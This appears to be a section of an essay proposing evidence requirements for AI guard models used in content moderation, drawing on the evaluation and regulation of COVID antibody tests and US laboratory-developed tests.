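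The number of bad tests is easy to exaggerate because some makers withdrew good products. *Evaluation of the analytical performance of anti-SARS-CoV-2 antibody test kits* reports that by October 2021, 37 of the kits US laboratories had tested were authorised and 65 had fallen short. BTNX's kit, one of those withdrawn, was right on all 50 positive samples and 116 of 117 negative ones over two rounds of testing.

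The same paper explains that kits must be tested on the same blood samples for their sensitivities to be comparable, because samples differ in how much antibody they contain. Dimech, Curley and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays*, tested 35 kits on one set of samples for the World Health Organization (WHO). Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 100% and specificity from 56% to 100%. The only kit with no false positives on any of the cross-reactivity and interference panels had the lowest sensitivity, 60%. Four kits gave clearly different results from one production lot to another.

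This comparison was much better than the early evidence, but it was slow. WHO began publishing results in July 2021, more than a year after the rush of new tests. Manufacturers also had to apply, and nine shortlisted ones withdrew, so the results may make the tests on the market look better than they were. An evaluator of guard models would face the same problem with online services whose developers refuse to take part, but it could test any guard with downloadable weights without the developer's involvement.

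### Evidence for three uses

The requirements below are a proposal, not an existing standard. They depend on what happens after the guard model flags something and how much harm a miss could cause. Automatic blocking requires its own listed evidence plus the evidence listed for sorting, and protection against severe harm requires everything in the table.

| Use | Evidence to add | Supplied by | Reason |
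|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting items for human review | Intended use, labelling policy and exact version tested | Developer | Error rates mean nothing without them |
| | Sensitivity and specificity for each category, with counts | Developer | They determine what reviewers never see and how much they have to read |
| | Results on about 100 harmful local messages per important category, and the local flag rate | Adopter | The developer's test data may look nothing like local traffic |
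| Blocking automatically in an ordinary product | Results on sources that the developer didn't train on | Developer or evaluator | Scores on familiar sources run high, and no reviewer corrects the errors |
| | False-alarm rates on harmless lookalikes and for each language or group of users | Developer and adopter | Each false alarm blocks someone, and the same people may suffer most of them |
| | Paired tests of spelling, format and style | Developer | A harmless change of wording shouldn't decide who gets blocked |
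| | A silent run, with labels for a sample of unflagged messages | Adopter | Stored test sets don't reveal faults in the live system or misses in real traffic |
| Protecting against severe harm | Enough harmful items to rule out an unacceptable miss rate, such as 300 with no misses for a limit of 1% | Evaluator | A perfect score on a smaller set could still hide too many misses |
| | Detection limits for veiled requests and long documents | Developer | A dangerous request may be neither explicit nor short |
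| | Attacks by outsiders who adapt and have a real attacker's access | Evaluator | Some users will work hard to get past the guard |
| | A test of the whole system, including a second safeguard | Adopter | No test of the guard alone limits what attackers can get through |

One guard can have several of these uses. In the homework chatbot, a bullying flag blocks the prompt, so the requirements for automatic blocking apply. A self-harm flag sends the prompt to a member of staff for review, but because a missed prompt could lead to a death, the school should ask for the severe-harm evidence in that category. A forum that uses the same guard to decide which posts its moderators read first needs only the evidence in the top three rows.

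A developer can also restrict its guard to uses that the evidence supports. ROOST reports that OpenAI gives access to its classifier for child sexual abuse images only to organisations that have a way to review and report flagged images.

The adopter still has to choose pass marks. WHO set two levels, acceptable and desirable, for each type of antibody test. For rapid tests, the acceptable level was at least 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and the desirable level was at least 95% and 99%. For IgG, the longer-lasting type of antibody, eight of the rapid tests that Dimech and colleagues examined met the acceptable level on both measures, and none met the desirable level. Having two levels lets a buyer choose an adequate product now while recognizing that it falls short of the desirable level.

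The four model cards compared earlier all lack something even from the first group.

### Who can afford this?

Volunteers who build a guard in their spare time can't pay specialists to label thousands of messages or outsiders to attack the model. If every release had to meet the full list, many of them would stop publishing.

The proposal ties the evidence requirement to how a guard is used. A volunteer can publish any guard, but an adopter who wants it to block people automatically has to find or produce the missing evidence. Reporting error counts takes a developer no extra work, and many adopters can manage local checks. If the school collects 300 harmful and 2,000 ordinary messages, and two people each spend 30 seconds labelling every message, the labelling takes about 38 hours in total.

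Independent testing is harder to pay for. Governments and WHO paid for the antibody comparisons, and manufacturers gave WHO the kits for free. Even then, WHO accepted only 45 of the 102 products submitted. Without a similar funder for guard models, an adopter may have to choose a large company's guard over a volunteer's better one because only the company's was tested independently. This objection still holds for the second and third uses.

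### Would publication help attackers?

Test prompts can leak into a guard model's training data, and published prompts can give attackers ideas. These are good reasons to keep many test items private, but they don't justify withholding error counts.

François and colleagues propose testing guards without releasing the test data, an approach they compare to the secure systems that let researchers analyse medical records without taking copies. A trusted body, such as NCMEC, would hold verified material on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive results by content type and demographic group, in a format ready for a model card. For abuse images, this may be the only lawful way for most developers to get an outside test.

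A closed server needs a limit on submissions, so that developers can't tune their guards to the hidden items, and an auditor to check the labels. With both in place, the objection is no longer a reason to withhold results, though it is still a good reason not to publish every prompt.

### Is a weak guard better than none?

Strict requirements can do harm by keeping useful products from people who need them. FDA Law Blog's *All Too Few (Two Year Version)* (2022), by lawyers who advise test makers, describes how this happened with tests for the coronavirus itself. Early in the pandemic, the FDA blocked laboratories from offering their own tests without authorisation and relied on one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. When that test proved flawed, laboratories had no alternative ready. Rinehart, in *Improving the FDA*, cites an estimate that rapid home tests would have prevented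 117,000 deaths if Americans had been able to buy them from June to December 2020. The figure depends on assumptions about how people would have used the tests, but the delay clearly did harm.

ROOST raises a similar worry about child safety, where tighter rules without better tools could leave only the largest companies able to comply.

But too little evidence also leaves organisations without a guard. François and colleagues say from experience that organisations routinely abandon child-safety tools because they can't evaluate the tools or work out how to integrate them.

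Whether a weak guard is better than none depends on how people change their behaviour in response to it. Westgard and Westgard point out that a false positive on an antibody test was dangerous because it could make someone believe they were immune. Similarly, a weak self-harm filter does little damage in a school whose teachers still watch for other signs, but if the school cuts its counselling staff because it has the filter, pupils may be worse off than before.

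The severe-harm requirements should therefore apply before an adopter relies on a guard, not before it installs one. An adopter with no better option can run an unproven guard alongside its existing safeguards, send the flags to reviewers, and set a deadline for the missing evidence. The FDA's May 2020 policy worked roughly this way, letting tests already on sale stay on the market while the agency reviewed the applications. The objection still matters for languages and harms with only one available guard and almost no test data. In those cases, an adopter may never get the evidence it needs to remove its other safeguards.

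### Adopters who write their own policy

Guard models that read the adopter's own policy may make validation on fixed categories obsolete. A developer's error rates for 14 fixed categories are of little use to an adopter who has added a fifteenth. As these models improve, more adopters may skip ready-made categories altogether.

This objection is partly right, because a developer can't test every adopter's policy in advance. But the adopter still needs to know how often the model applies its policy correctly, and Hu's experiments showed how much a change of wording can shift the error rates. Newer models are probably steadier than the small ones in that study, but an adopter can only find out by testing. A practical way to do this is to rerun the saved local messages after every policy change. Running a few hundred takes minutes, though relabelling the ones that the new policy treats differently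 takes longer.

An adopter in this position resembles a laboratory that develops its own test. Americans have argued for decades over who should check such tests, a dispute Papagiannopoulos traces in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. The FDA gained broad powers over medical devices in 1976 but mostly left laboratories' own tests alone, because hospitals typically made them in small numbers for their own patients. By 2024 large laboratories were selling complex tests nationwide. In May of that year the FDA issued a rule that would have treated all laboratory-developed tests as medical devices and phased in the requirements over four years.

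The FDA argued that existing laboratory rules cover how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers whether the test's design gives clinically valid results. Laboratories replied that a test is a professional service, which Congress had already put under separate rules. The FDA expected compliance to cost laboratories more than $1 billion a year, an average of over $800,000 for each of the 1,181 it thought the rule would initially affect.

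On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. It held that a "device" is a physical product, and that a laboratory using instruments to perform a test no more manufactures a device than a surgeon does by operating. The government did not appeal, and the FDA restored the old wording on 19 September, according to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) from AABB, a blood-banking association that had opposed the rule.

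The court decided only what the statute allows, not whether the extra evidence would have been worth the money. Laboratories also still need certification, regular inspections and proficiency tests several times a year after the ruling. Most organisations that write their own moderation policy have no similar supervision, so the case is a weak precedent for leaving them to check themselves.

Proficiency testing would be the easiest of these checks to copy. Every few months, an evaluator could send many adopters the same unlabelled messages and a short written policy, then compare their systems' verdicts with labels from a panel. This would measure how well each system follows a policy, but not whether the adopter's own policy is good.

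### Rules, standards and shared bodies

François and colleagues write that the EU AI Act is turning transparency requirements like those behind model cards into law. The Act's accuracy requirements are narrower: developers of high-risk systems must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but ordinary content filtering isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If a guard is part of a listed system, such as one that ranks job applicants, the guard may have to meet the accuracy requirements too.

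The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations show that a system is valid and reliable for its use and document its limits. Among international standards, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to measure a classifier's performance. An adopter could cite ISO/IEC TS 4213 in a contract to make a developer report results properly. None of these documents sets a minimum sensitivity for a guard model.

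IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* describes new rules from Britain's communications regulator that extend the hash-matching requirement to more websites, including pornography services. Hash matching finds only known images, so a site can meet the requirement without learning how accurate a classifier is on new ones.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate and keeps some of its prompts private. Meta based Llama Guard's categories on the consortium's list of hazards. But AILuminate grades chatbots' replies, so it doesn't give adopters a guard's miss rate or false-alarm rate. MLCommons could naturally extend it to guards, since it already has the hazard list and the private prompts.

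ROOST mainly offers free software. Osprey applies an organisation's rules to activity in real time, Coop lets reviewers assess flagged items, and the Model Community distributes open safety models. Coop also displays model-card fields for every outside classifier it connects to, even when the developer left them empty. This display is free to adopters and makes missing evidence hard to overlook.

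ROOST has also started research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of tools that detect child sexual abuse material. It reports that OpenAI's model card calls for shared, independent benchmarks in this field. ROOST could help run them, but its partners include OpenAI, Google and Roblox, which all release guard models, so it would need to let someone else choose the test items or check the results.

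An academic centre might have fewer ties. The UK government asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on online harms, to evaluate five prototype tools for detecting abuse in encrypted messaging. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* describes the work as the first independent public evaluation of its kind that REPHRAIN knew of. The government had also funded the five tools, so even this evaluation depended on a sponsor with an interest in the outcome.
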